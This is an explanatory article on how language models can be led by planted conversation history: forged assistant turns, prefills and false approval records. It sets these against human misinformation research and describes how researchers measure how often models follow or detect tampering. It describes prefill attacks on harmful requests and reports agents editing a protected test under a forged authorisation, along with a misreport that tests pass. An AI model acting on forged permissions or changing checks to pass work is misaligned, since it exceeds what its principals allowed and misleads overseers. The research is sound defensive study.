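# How language models come to trust fabricated conversation history

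## What a language model receives as its past

A large language model is a computer program that extends text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these programs further on conversations to produce chat models, which respond to a question by adding an answer. A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude appears to remember what both sides said a minute ago because it receives the whole conversation again, as text, before each reply. It has no other record of what was said.

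A language model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next word, and some of that text can be false. Someone may have altered an earlier answer, written the first words of the next one, or added a permission that nobody gave. A planted record is any text in the context that misstates what anyone said, did or permitted earlier. Whether a model notices a planted record, and whether it goes along with one, depends first on how software assembles the conversation.

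### Between two turns

A turn is one message in a conversation. When a user sends a new message, the program that runs the chat adds it to the end of all the earlier ones and sends the whole conversation to the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, calls the interface stateless by default for this reason. OpenAI's *Conversation state* illustrates the same procedure with a knock-knock joke. The developer's request contains the user's opening line, an assistant reply asking who is there, and the user's next line, and the model writes the next reply. The developer typed all three lines, including the assistant's, which no model generated.

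Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer sends only the new text. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens as input each time.

Every message in the list has a role label that tells the model whose message it is: system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), user, assistant (the model) or tool. Software then converts the list into a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source library, stresses that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, in which special control tokens mark the roles. The choice of markers is fairly arbitrary. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. The model responds as the assistant because the string ends with the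 marker that opens an assistant message. If the program leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Labels also indicate how the model should treat the text that follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended scheme: a user label marks outside text that needs a response, a tool label marks outside text to use but never obey, and an assistant label marks the model's own output, to "trust and continue". Labels differ in authority too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) ranks them for OpenAI's coding agent, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. So the label that marks text as the model's own has the least authority to give instructions.

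### What the formula leaves out

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The bar reads "given". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, a loop that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines as autoregressive generation. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) writes the formula with two sets of letters, x for the tokens that somebody supplied and t for the tokens that the model has generated so far:

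P(tₖ | x₁, …, x_N, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The model's prediction is conditioned on both sets of tokens, with no separate variable for who wrote them. Information about authorship comes only from the text itself, through role labels, which are one or a few tokens long, and writing style, which is a pattern spread over many tokens.

If someone deletes a model's last reply and retypes it token for token, the model cannot tell, because the sequence is the same and so are the probabilities. A model can notice a planted record only if the text differs from what the model would have written or fits badly with the text around it. Models cache intermediate results for earlier tokens while they generate, but this only saves time. Recomputing from the text gives the same results, apart from rounding, so the cache provides no independent record against which to check the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness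 in Large Language Models* reports that models can to some extent recall their earlier internal representations and tell them apart from raw text, but in an ordinary conversation the model computes those representations from the context too.

Authorship can still affect a model's predictions. Researchers call text that the model generated in the current conversation on-policy, and anything else off-policy. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models predict the next token with much more confidence when they continue their own text. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens, was three to four times lower than on off-policy text. Only the assistant marker labeled text as the model's own, and the effect persisted when the off-policy text was another model's answers under the same marker.

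### Who can write into the history

The developer's program assembles the request, so the developer can write the visible text of the model's earlier replies. Anthropic says, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." The model's private reasoning is harder to alter. OpenAI returns it in encrypted form, and Anthropic requires developers to send reasoning blocks back unchanged while a model is using tools.

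An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, works inside a harness, the software that stores its messages, runs its tools and builds its context. Harnesses also write a good deal of text themselves. Bolin describes how Codex inserts a developer message about file permissions and network access before the user's first message. It then adds a message under the user label that gives the current folder and the user's command shell, and sometimes another with instructions from several sources. If the folder changes later, Codex adds another user-labelled message to report it. These messages are accurate and useful, but they mean that a user label does not show that a person typed the words.

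When the model outputs a request to run a command or open a web page, the harness appends the result to the context, including whatever the page's author chose to write. In long tasks, the harness may also replace an overlong conversation with a summary, which is called compaction, or load notes from earlier sessions. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) distinguishes harnesses that give the summarising model a list of messages, with the role in its own field, from harnesses that flatten everything into one string, where outside text can imitate the role labels because they are ordinary characters. A record can also be false without anyone forging it, and *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces cases in which a mere restatement became a change of permission in an agent's memory.

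The remaining possible author of the assistant turns is another model. Services switch models in the middle of a conversation because of an upgrade, a routing rule or an outage, and several coding tools have a command for switching. The new model then receives the previous model's replies under the assistant label.

### Tea, coffee and three kinds of planted record

A user asks a chat model whether tea or coffee is better for a long afternoon of reading. The model recommends tea because it is gentler over several cups. The user then asks what to eat with it.

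Before sending this second question to the model, the program changes the stored reply to recommend coffee. The context now contains a forged turn, a complete earlier message attributed to a speaker who never wrote it. The model will probably suggest something that goes with coffee, and nothing else in the conversation would lead it to do otherwise.

Now go back to the first question and suppose that the program, instead of letting the model begin, writes "Coffee, because" at the start of its answer. This is a prefill, text at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. The arithmetic shows why prefills have such a grip. The probability of a whole answer is a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

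p(a₁, a₂, …, aₘ | c) = p(a₁ | c) × p(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × p(aₘ | c, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Here c is the context and the a's are the tokens of the answer. A prefill of k tokens fixes the first k of them, and the model samples only from the remaining factors. Even if the model had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening with "Coffee", that probability doesn't affect the answer when the prefill supplies the word.

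The third case is a false approval record. An approval record is text stating that someone with authority permitted an action. Suppose a model can order groceries, and the user has told it to ask before buying anything. A line then appears in the model's notes falsely stating that the user has approved a kilogram of coffee beans. This line changes what the model appears free to do, without attributing any opinion to it. The categories can overlap, since a false approval may take the form of a forged user turn.

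Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a set-up almost this plain in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions on which a model's answer stayed the same through seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one side or the other into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. They chose mild topics because a model that rejects a planted confession of wanting to take over the world may be reacting to the content, without recognising that it didn't write the words.

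### Why developers may edit history at all

Most edited history is harmless. Developers can use a prefill to force an answer into a fixed format. In Anthropic's example, the developer supplies the words "The answer is" and an opening bracket, so the model only has to add the letter of a multiple-choice option. Hugging Face gives a similar example in which the prefill is the beginning of a data record. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept a prefill, but later ones return an error, and developers can get a fixed format by other means. Anthropic's current models do still accept forged turns.

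Handing a conversation from one model to another is also routine, and there is evidence that the inherited text matters even when nobody means to deceive. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a conversation up to the last turn and another finish it, for every pairing of nine models. On a test of accumulating instructions, switching models changed success rates by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the pairings showed a statistically clear effect. More tellingly, when asked about a passage that stayed in the context throughout, the second model sometimes kept to its predecessor's answers when it could have checked the passage again.

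In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the transcript itself. They switched models partway through software repairs, keeping the edited files and either passing on or dropping the full record of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84% of the tasks alone, 80% when it took over only the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's files, and 68% when it also received Luna's record. The record helped in the other direction, where Luna solved 81% with Sol's record and 75% without it. Relying on an inherited record can therefore help or hurt, depending on which model produced it.

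Researchers also use replayed transcripts to test models. In one case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a model takes over a session in which a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, has already reported that a set of software tests passes. The tests pass because a colleague quietly loosened one of them, and the smaller model never opened the log that shows the change. The new model receives the report as its own earlier work and must decide whether to correct it.

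Safety researchers edit conversation history to put models in situations they would seldom reach on their own. In some evaluations, Wang and colleagues explain, researchers give a model a transcript in which it seems to have begun a seriously harmful action, and record whether it continues. If the model recognises that it didn't write the words, its good behaviour afterwards is weaker evidence of how it would act if it had really begun the action.

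### Three senses of trust

"Trusting" a planted record can mean that a model continues the text, claims it as its own, or acts on it. In the tea conversation, the model continues the text when it suggests a biscuit to go with coffee. It claims the text as its own if the user asks whether it recommended coffee and it answers yes, perhaps explaining why. It acts on the text when it orders the beans.

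Continuing from supplied text is weak evidence that a model accepts the text as its own. A user who asks what to eat with coffee presumably has coffee, and the model can answer helpfully without any view about who recommended it. Wang and colleagues found that a model can follow text it disowns and depart from text it accepts as its own. When they supplied the opening of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in 28% of cases but, when asked afterwards, said the words were not its own. When they forged an earlier turn, it moved back towards its real preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the forged words as its own. G. and Lindsey offer a partial explanation, at least for the open model they examined. Its judgement of whether someone had prefilled its answer relied on a different internal mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text.

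Whether a model acts on a message also depends on considerations that have little to do with who wrote it, such as what the rules forbid and how easy the action is. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents repair tasks that they could not complete without editing a protected test, and in some runs added a false message saying that someone in charge had authorised the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit. With a full set of editing tools, GPT-5.6 Sol considered making it in five of seven runs and did so in two. With a more cumbersome way of changing files, it considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. The numbers are small, but the approval was false in both settings, so its falseness does not explain the difference.

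## How misleading information changes what people remember

Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown people an accident or a theft, described it wrongly afterwards, and then asked them what happened. The wrong description makes people's reports less accurate, and psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants. The average effect is a substantial 0.735 standard deviations, but it varies so much between studies that the term may cover several related phenomena.

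A witness may give a wrong report because they lost the memory, never formed it, or still have it but defer to what somebody else said. Similarly, a language model may go along with a planted record for more than one reason.

### One verb and some broken glass

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The question had five versions, each with a different verb and given to nine students. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 mph on average. The average was 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speed made little difference to the estimates. Some of the films were staged crashes at known speeds, and students put a 20 mph collision at 37.7 mph and one of the 40 mph collisions at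 36.1.

The verb may only have swayed people who were unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph, without changing what they remembered. Loftus and Palmer therefore tested whether it could also make people remember something that was neither in the film nor mentioned in the question. They showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident, then asked 50 of them about the speed using "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass, among other questions. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed.

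Students who thought the cars were going fast might have inferred that there must have been glass. To check, Loftus and Palmer compared students who had given similar speed estimates. Among those who guessed 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Averaged over all speeds, the gap between the verbs was about 12 percentage points, down from 18 before the adjustment, so higher speed estimates explain only part of it. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn later merge into one memory, and that people then can't tell the two sources apart. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said that there was no glass.

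### The stop sign and the yield sign

The best-known experiments on the effect come from Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. In one of them, 195 students saw 30 slides of a red Datsun that turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it waiting at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions. One asked whether another car had overtaken the Datsun while it waited at the sign, and it named the right sign for some students and the wrong one for others. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before.

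When the question had named the right sign, 75% of participants chose correctly. When it had named the wrong one, 41% did, below the 50% expected from guessing. The 34-point gap overstates the effect of the misinformation, because the more accurate group had been reminded of the right sign. In a later experiment with different slides, the comparison group read nothing about the critical details. Students chose correctly 70.8% of the time without misinformation and 55.3% of the time with it.

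Misleading questions also did more damage when they came later. In an experiment with 648 students and delays of up to a week, 46% chose the right sign if the misleading question came straight after the slides, but only 31.5% did if it came just before the test. Students who read nothing about a sign were guessing by the second day, so they had little memory of the real sign left by the time a late suggestion came. Any mention of a sign, true or false, made students more confident. After a late misleading question, they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

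The students may have remembered the sign correctly and chosen the wrong one to be obliging. To test this, Loftus and colleagues explained the purpose of the study to another group after the test, and asked them to state separately which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, two (12%) now said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This suggests that deliberate compliance is uncommon, but the sample is tiny, and the students had already committed themselves to an answer.

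It was also unclear how many people had noticed the sign at all. When 90 students drew what they remembered of the scene right after seeing the slides, 45% included the correct sign. The others may have noticed it without drawing it, but some had probably never formed a memory that a misleading question could damage.

### Is the original memory still there?

McCloskey and Zaragoza built on that possibility in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), arguing that misinformation does not change the original memory. On their account, people who never took in the detail adopt the suggestion because they have no memory of their own to report, and some people who remember both versions choose the suggestion because they trust the experimenter's memory more than their own.

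Their evidence came from a modified test. People might see a man with a hammer and later read that he had a screwdriver. In the usual test, they choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. The modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, which they have neither seen nor read about, so they can't choose the suggested answer.

Some invented numbers show why the change matters. If 40 people in 100 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, half of the guesses are right and 70 people answer correctly. If 30 of those 60 have read about the screwdriver and choose it, only the other 30 guess. The score drops to 40 + 15 = 55, although nobody has forgotten anything. On the modified test, the 30 who read about the screwdriver have to guess too, and the score returns to 70. If misinformation had erased the hammer from people's memories, the score would stay below 70. McCloskey and Zaragoza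 found no difference between misled people and others on the modified test.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the test was not sensitive enough to detect a small loss. In the same example, suppose the misinformation erased the memory of the hammer for four of the 40 people who had it. Two of the four would still guess correctly, so the score would fall only from 70 to 68. They pointed to a study by Benzing, who asked people to spread betting points over four possible objects, so that a guess looked different from a confident answer. Misled people then did worse even on the modified test. The effect was much smaller than on the usual test, however, and Loftus and her colleagues accepted that a good part of the original effect may come from people who had never taken in the detail.

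Loftus and colleagues also had evidence of blended memories. People who saw a green car drive past an accident, and later read that it was blue, tended to pick blue or bluish green when asked to match its colour on a wheel of 30 shades. Bluish green seems to combine what they saw with what they read. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that people remember both colours and deliberately choose a shade in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people defended their blends so confidently. That is a weak argument, because the 1978 experiments had found that misinformation raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

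Later evidence supports a weaker version of the memory-loss claim. A 1994 meta-analysis by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi found a small but reliable effect on the modified test, as Blank and Launay (2014) note in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) had already treated memory impairment as one of several ways a wrong report can arise.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren, Loftus and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with a car accident filmed in a video game. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. The effect was smaller but remained when the test used four options and betting points, so people's wish to give the expected answer explains only part of it. The team then presented the misleading version before the event, and the effect disappeared. This is consistent with later information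 overwriting or blocking earlier information. If a suggestion won simply because it was more active in memory, it should have done harm in either position. Wiechert and colleagues are cautious about this result because changing the order may have had effects of its own.

It may be impossible to tell whether the original memory survives unchanged. Loftus and her co-authors made this point in 1985 and suggested instead studying what people honestly believe they remember.

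### Working out where a memory came from

A person can keep both memories and still answer incorrectly by mistaking which one came from the slides. Source monitoring is judging where a remembered item came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it. It also mentions a witness who has to decide whether they saw a defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later.

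Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in a paper also titled *Source Monitoring*, set out a framework for these judgements and applied it to eyewitness testimony, among other things. It treats the source of a memory as something people infer. Take a student who saw a stop sign, read about a yield sign and now faces the two slides:

1. The yield sign comes to mind, along with whatever else the student remembers about it, such as its colour, its position on the corner or the wording of a question.
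2. The student compares these details with what memories of seeing and of reading are usually like. A vivid picture suggests the slides, and a remembered phrase suggests the questionnaire. This tends to happen quickly and without much thought.
3. The student may then reason more slowly from other knowledge. Someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined it.
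4. The student decides whether the evidence is good enough. The standard depends on goals and biases, and a witness in court will presumably set it higher than a student filling in a form for course credit.

Imagination interferes with the second step, because picturing a yield sign while reading about one gives the memory the visual detail that normally comes from seeing. There is a hint of this in the 1978 experiments, where misinformation did less harm when it replaced a pair of skis with a shovel than when it replaced one traffic sign with another. Loftus and colleagues suggested that the shovel people imagined seldom matched the one on the test slide, whereas stop signs all look alike.

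Source confusion and compliance can produce the same wrong answer, but an instruction that Lindsay introduced to this research in 1990 helps separate them. Before the test, researchers tell people that the story they read contained no correct answers. Someone who remembers reading about the screwdriver then has a reason not to choose it, so choosing it suggests source confusion. Blank and Launay report that, when asked directly where a detail came from, people often say they saw things they had only read about.

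### Noticing the mismatch

Misinformation doesn't mislead everyone, possibly because some people notice the error as they read. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, tested this in four experiments with 570 people. In the first, 180 students watched slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet, then read an account of the theft one sentence at a time on a computer that recorded their reading speed. One version of the account changed details, such as turning a tavern sign into a restaurant sign. Students who read this version got 44% of the critical questions wrong, against 29% for those who read a neutral version. Among the students given false details, slower readers resisted them better.

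In the second experiment, slow readers also noticed more mismatches. Slow readers might just be more careful people, so in the last two experiments the researchers told some participants to read slowly and others to read quickly. The slow group noticed more mismatches in one experiment and resisted misinformation better in the other. Reading slowly therefore causes people to do both, and it is reasonable to infer that they resist misinformation because they notice mismatches, although neither experiment manipulated noticing directly.

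This idea, which psychologists call discrepancy detection, also helps explain some older results. A misleading suggestion distorts memory more when it comes later, because people remember less of the original event to compare it with. The wording of a question also matters. Tousignant and colleagues describe an experiment in which people more readily accepted an invented moustache when a question mentioned it in passing than when the question was about the moustache.

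People can notice a mismatch and still be misled. A person may remember a stop sign, read about a yield sign and conclude that their own memory is wrong. In 1979 Loftus reported that people rejected a blatantly false detail, and that encountering one protected them against subtler errors. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated that work as a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. They could not reproduce either finding, and Loftus (2025) acknowledges this in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*. If even obvious errors can mislead people, discrepancy detection explains less than it once seemed to.

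### Warnings, and memories that people can give up

If careful reading helps, a warning should help too. Greene, Flynn and Loftus tested this in 1982 by telling some participants that the police cadet who wrote the account was inexperienced. The warning reduced the misinformation effect only when it came before the account. People who received it just before reading also read more slowly.

Later warnings worked better than that experiment suggested. Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which the warning came immediately before the memory test, when it could no longer change how people had read the account. They measured the effect of misinformation with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by incorrect ones) for people without misinformation by the odds for misled people. A ratio of 1 means no effect. For memory of the original detail, the ratio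 fell from 3.40 without a warning to 1.47 with one. If 80% of people answer correctly without misinformation, those ratios mean that about 54% of misled people answer correctly without a warning and 73% with one. A similar measure of how readily people accepted the false detail fell from 4.84 to 2.10.

Blank and Launay say that warnings reduced both effects to 43% of their original size, but that figure comes from dividing one odds ratio by the other, which treats 0 rather than 1 as the ratio for no effect. On the logarithmic scale they used to pool the studies, about 31% of the effect on memory for the original detail remained, and about 47% of the effect on acceptance of the false one. Warnings barely reduced the accuracy of people who had not been exposed to misinformation. A warning can't restore a lost memory, so many misled people must still have been able to retrieve the original detail,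 which supports part of McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument.

Neither being more specific about the error nor discrediting the person who supplied the misinformation clearly changed how well a warning worked. Explaining the experiment's purpose seemed to help, though the evidence comes from only three papers. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, add that a warning given straight after the misinformation has worked when people encountered the false detail once but not when they encountered it repeatedly. Warnings given before the misinformation can lose their effect over a long delay.

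Some researchers have planted memories of whole events. In the "lost in the mall" study of 1995, interviewers worked with a relative to invent a story about the participant getting lost in a shopping centre as a child. About a quarter of participants came to remember all or part of it. A pooled analysis of eight such studies found a rate of around 30%, but the rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a memory. One study reported that 70% of participants falsely remembered committing a crime. Loftus and colleagues describe in their review how other researchers recoded the interviews, classing 26% as false memories and another 43% as false beliefs, in which people accept that an event happened without remembering it.

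People can also give up false memories. In *Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Can Be Reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues first planted false childhood events over several interviews. They then told participants that an apparent memory can come from family stories, and that repeated interviewing can create false memories. The rate of false memories fell to about its level at the first interview, while memories of real events were affected much less.

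### What carries over to language models

Suppose a model recommended tea, but its stored reply now recommends coffee. Unlike a witness misled about a stop sign, who has, or once had, a memory trace of the sign, the model has no trace of its original reply. It has only a trained tendency to prefer tea when it reads that question. From this it might infer that the coffee answer is out of character, as someone might doubt an old diary entry that praises a film they are sure they would have hated.

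The comparison is closer when someone inserts text partway through a model's answer. Suppose the model has written "For a long afternoon of reading, I would choose" and the software then inserts "coffee". While processing the earlier words, the model may have computed internal states that favour "tea" as the next word. These states remain available as it continues. They can conflict with "coffee" roughly as a remembered stop sign conflicts with a question about a yield sign, although the model never wrote "tea".

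Source monitoring is probably the theory that applies best to language models, because it is about drawing inferences from clues and doesn't depend on how brains store memories. For a model, the clues are role labels and style. The theory suggests that models will make the most mistakes when planted text resembles their own writing, and that their standard of evidence will change with the task. A model might therefore judge authorship more carefully when asked about it directly than it does in ordinary conversation.

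Discrepancy detection suggests that models will follow a planted record less often when it clashes with a strong preference or with the surrounding text. Here, preference strength takes the place of memory strength. But people who notice a mismatch sometimes go along with the false version anyway. Wang and colleagues found that a model can also follow words it disowns, which is a reason to measure noticing a mismatch and following the false version separately in models too.

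The broken glass finding suggests testing whether a planted record also leads a model to add false details of its own. A model asked why it recommended coffee might say that the user seemed tired, when nobody had mentioned tiredness. People do something similar in choice blindness studies, where they give reasons for choices they never made.

The long dispute over whether the original memory survives mostly doesn't apply to language models. Researchers can't check whether a witness still has a memory of a stop sign, but they can control what stays in a model's context. They can keep the original reply beside a false account of it, or replace the reply with the false account. Neither changes the model itself, so its tendency to recommend tea returns in full once they remove the planted text. The modified test is still a useful design. After planting a recommendation of coffee, a researcher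 could ask the model to choose between tea and fruit juice. If the answer changed, the planted text would have done more than supply a word to repeat.

A warning given after misinformation can help people recall what they originally saw. A model can't retrieve a reply that a forged turn has replaced, so a warning might help only by leading it to discount the forged reply and answer afresh. Blank and Launay's results therefore can't be used to estimate how much warnings would help models.

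Sleep, alcohol and stress can all affect how easily people are misled, but they have no obvious counterpart in models. Neither does forgetting over a week, because text in a context doesn't fade with time. The closest equivalent is compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text. The summary may leave out the detail that would have exposed a false claim, and the model then has nothing to compare the claim with.

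## How trust in a planted record is measured

Suppose a researcher forges a turn recommending coffee, asks the model for its final choice and gets coffee 70 times in 100. If the model chooses coffee 10 times in 100 without the forged turn, the planted record accounts for only 60 of the 70. The basic measure of following is therefore a difference between two rates:

effect on following = P(follows | planted) − P(follows | not planted)

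A model follows a planted record when its final answer or action agrees with what the record implies. How often the model would do the same without the record also matters, even for questions on which it seems always to give the same answer. A model that picks the other option one time in ten would still have about a 48% chance of passing the seven-rewording filter that Wang and colleagues used (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

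Resistance is the share of planted cases in which the model moves away from what the text implies:

resistance = 1 − P(follows | planted)

Wang and colleagues count hedging as resistance, so a model that answers "I like both" after a planted argument for coffee counts as resisting it. Measuring resistance also requires a baseline, because models sometimes abandon answers they really gave. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its own unaltered reply in about 1% of cases, and in 12% when a system message had warned it about planted text.

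When the planted record is a permission, there are two steps to measure. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, false authority forms when an agent's memory shows an action as permitted although the true history forbids it. The agent may then act on that memory. Among forbidden requests,

P(forms and acts) = P(forms) × P(acts | forms)

If an agent's memory wrongly authorizes 20% of forbidden requests and the agent acts on 90% of those, 18% of forbidden requests end in an action that the memory wrongly allowed. Agents may also take forbidden actions when their memory is correct, and researchers count those separately.

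An agent could score zero on this measure by refusing everything. The study therefore pairs each forbidden request with a permitted one that differs in a single detail, and records how often the agent carries out the permitted one. To check whether the false memory causes the action, the researchers replace it with a correct memory and repeat the same request.

### Asking a model whether the words are its own

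Detection requires a different pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of planted turns that the model flags as not its own. The correct rejection rate is the share of genuine turns that it leaves unflagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine turns that it flags. Averaging the first two gives

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + correct rejection rate) / 2

On this measure, guessing scores 50%, and a model that disowns everything also scores 50% because it gets every planted turn right and every genuine turn wrong. Wang and colleagues use this measure because models differ widely in how readily they disown text. They also measure unprompted detection by asking models only to continue a conversation and counting how many mention tampering.

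Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to push ten open models into answering harmful requests. They then asked each model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Their measure is the recognition gap:

recognition gap = P(claims | genuine) − P(claims | planted)

If every turn that a model doesn't claim counts as flagged, this gap is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A balanced accuracy of 60% therefore equals a gap of 20 percentage points. The two studies differ more in the questions they put to the model than in how they calculate the score. A model can regret words that it wrote, so denying that it meant them is weaker evidence that it detected a planted turn than denying that it wrote them.

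The gap also depends on which requests researchers include. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 34 points on requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe, and 28 points on all requests.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose model A flags 60% of planted turns and 40% of genuine ones, while model B flags 20% of planted turns and no genuine ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 60% and a recognition gap of 20 points, but they would behave very differently in ordinary use, where planted histories are presumably rare.

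Say that one history in a hundred is planted and each model checks 10,000. Model A flags 60 of the 100 planted histories and 3,960 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 1.5% of its alarms are right. Model B raises just 20 alarms, all of them right, and misses 80 planted histories. In general, with hit rate H, false alarm rate F and a share p of planted histories,

P(planted | flagged) = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

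Model B's perfect record depends on its false alarm rate really being zero. If a test included only 100 genuine turns and the model flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, model B would raise 297 false alarms alongside its 20 correct ones, and only about 6% of its alarms would be right. Researchers therefore need to test many genuine turns before they can say how far to trust an alarm.

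Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily it raises an alarm. Imagine that every turn gives the model some amount of suspicion. The amounts for genuine turns form one bell curve and those for planted turns form another, and the model flags any turn above a threshold. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. Response bias, also called the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are

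d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is response bias. The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the model is biased against raising an alarm.

For model A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is about 0.5 and c is 0. It can barely tell the two kinds of turn apart, and it has no bias either way. Model B's false alarm rate of zero makes z infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of when models refuse requests, handles this with a log-linear correction, which adds half an alarm to each count and one turn to each total. With 100 turns of each kind, model B's d′ becomes 1.75 and its c becomes 1.7. With 1,000 of each, its d′ would be 2.45, so d′ depends partly on the size of the test. In both cases, model B is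 far more sensitive than model A and far more biased against flagging turns.

The distinction matters when someone tries to improve a model. If model A raised its threshold until it flagged 20% of planted turns, as model B does, it would still flag about 9% of genuine ones. Assuming model B's d′ is 1.75, lowering its threshold to the midpoint would raise its balanced accuracy to about 81%. A warning that increases both hits and false alarms may have lowered the threshold without making the model better at telling planted turns from genuine ones.

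Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that bias can't explain why a model does worse than chance at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A general preference for one answer affects all texts alike, so sensitivity below zero means that the model treats evidence for one answer as evidence for the other. Laubrock also told models what share of the texts came from an AI, and compared the change in their answers with that of an ideal judge. The same test would suit planted turns. If the stated share of planted turns fell from one in two to one in a hundred, an ideal judge's odds that a given turn was planted would fall by a factor of 99.

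The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which looked at how well models tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones, found unequal widths in every model. A safer method is to ask the model to rate its suspicion of each turn from 0 to 100, then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a random planted turn gets a higher rating than a random genuine one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues calculated both measures for 14 models, and the results sometimes conflicted. Mistral Small 24B had an AUROC of 0.60, which is above chance, but a d′ of −0.01.

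### Ruling out other explanations

A model may deny writing a planted turn because the turn expresses an opinion it disagrees with, contains harmful content or includes a stray mark left by the software. Researchers have controlled for all three, and have also tested genuine transcripts and different question wordings, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues used all of these checks.

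To test whether a model is reacting to the opinion in planted text, researchers can also plant text that agrees with the model's own view. Wang and colleagues planted arguments both for the option a model already preferred and for the one it didn't. If a model that prefers tea flags a foreign argument for coffee but accepts an equally foreign one for tea, it is probably reacting to the opinion. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* makes a similar comparison in human memory. It compares people's accuracy on details they were misinformed about with their accuracy on control details and on details that later information described consistently.

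To control for harmful content, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each harmful prefill with one of the model's own answers to an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis, cut to the same length. The recognition gap disappeared for two Qwen models, which suggests that they had been reacting to harm, but it persisted for two Gemma models. However, a model might disown an answer that opens with irrelevant remarks because the opening is odd. Harmless text on the right topic would be a better control.

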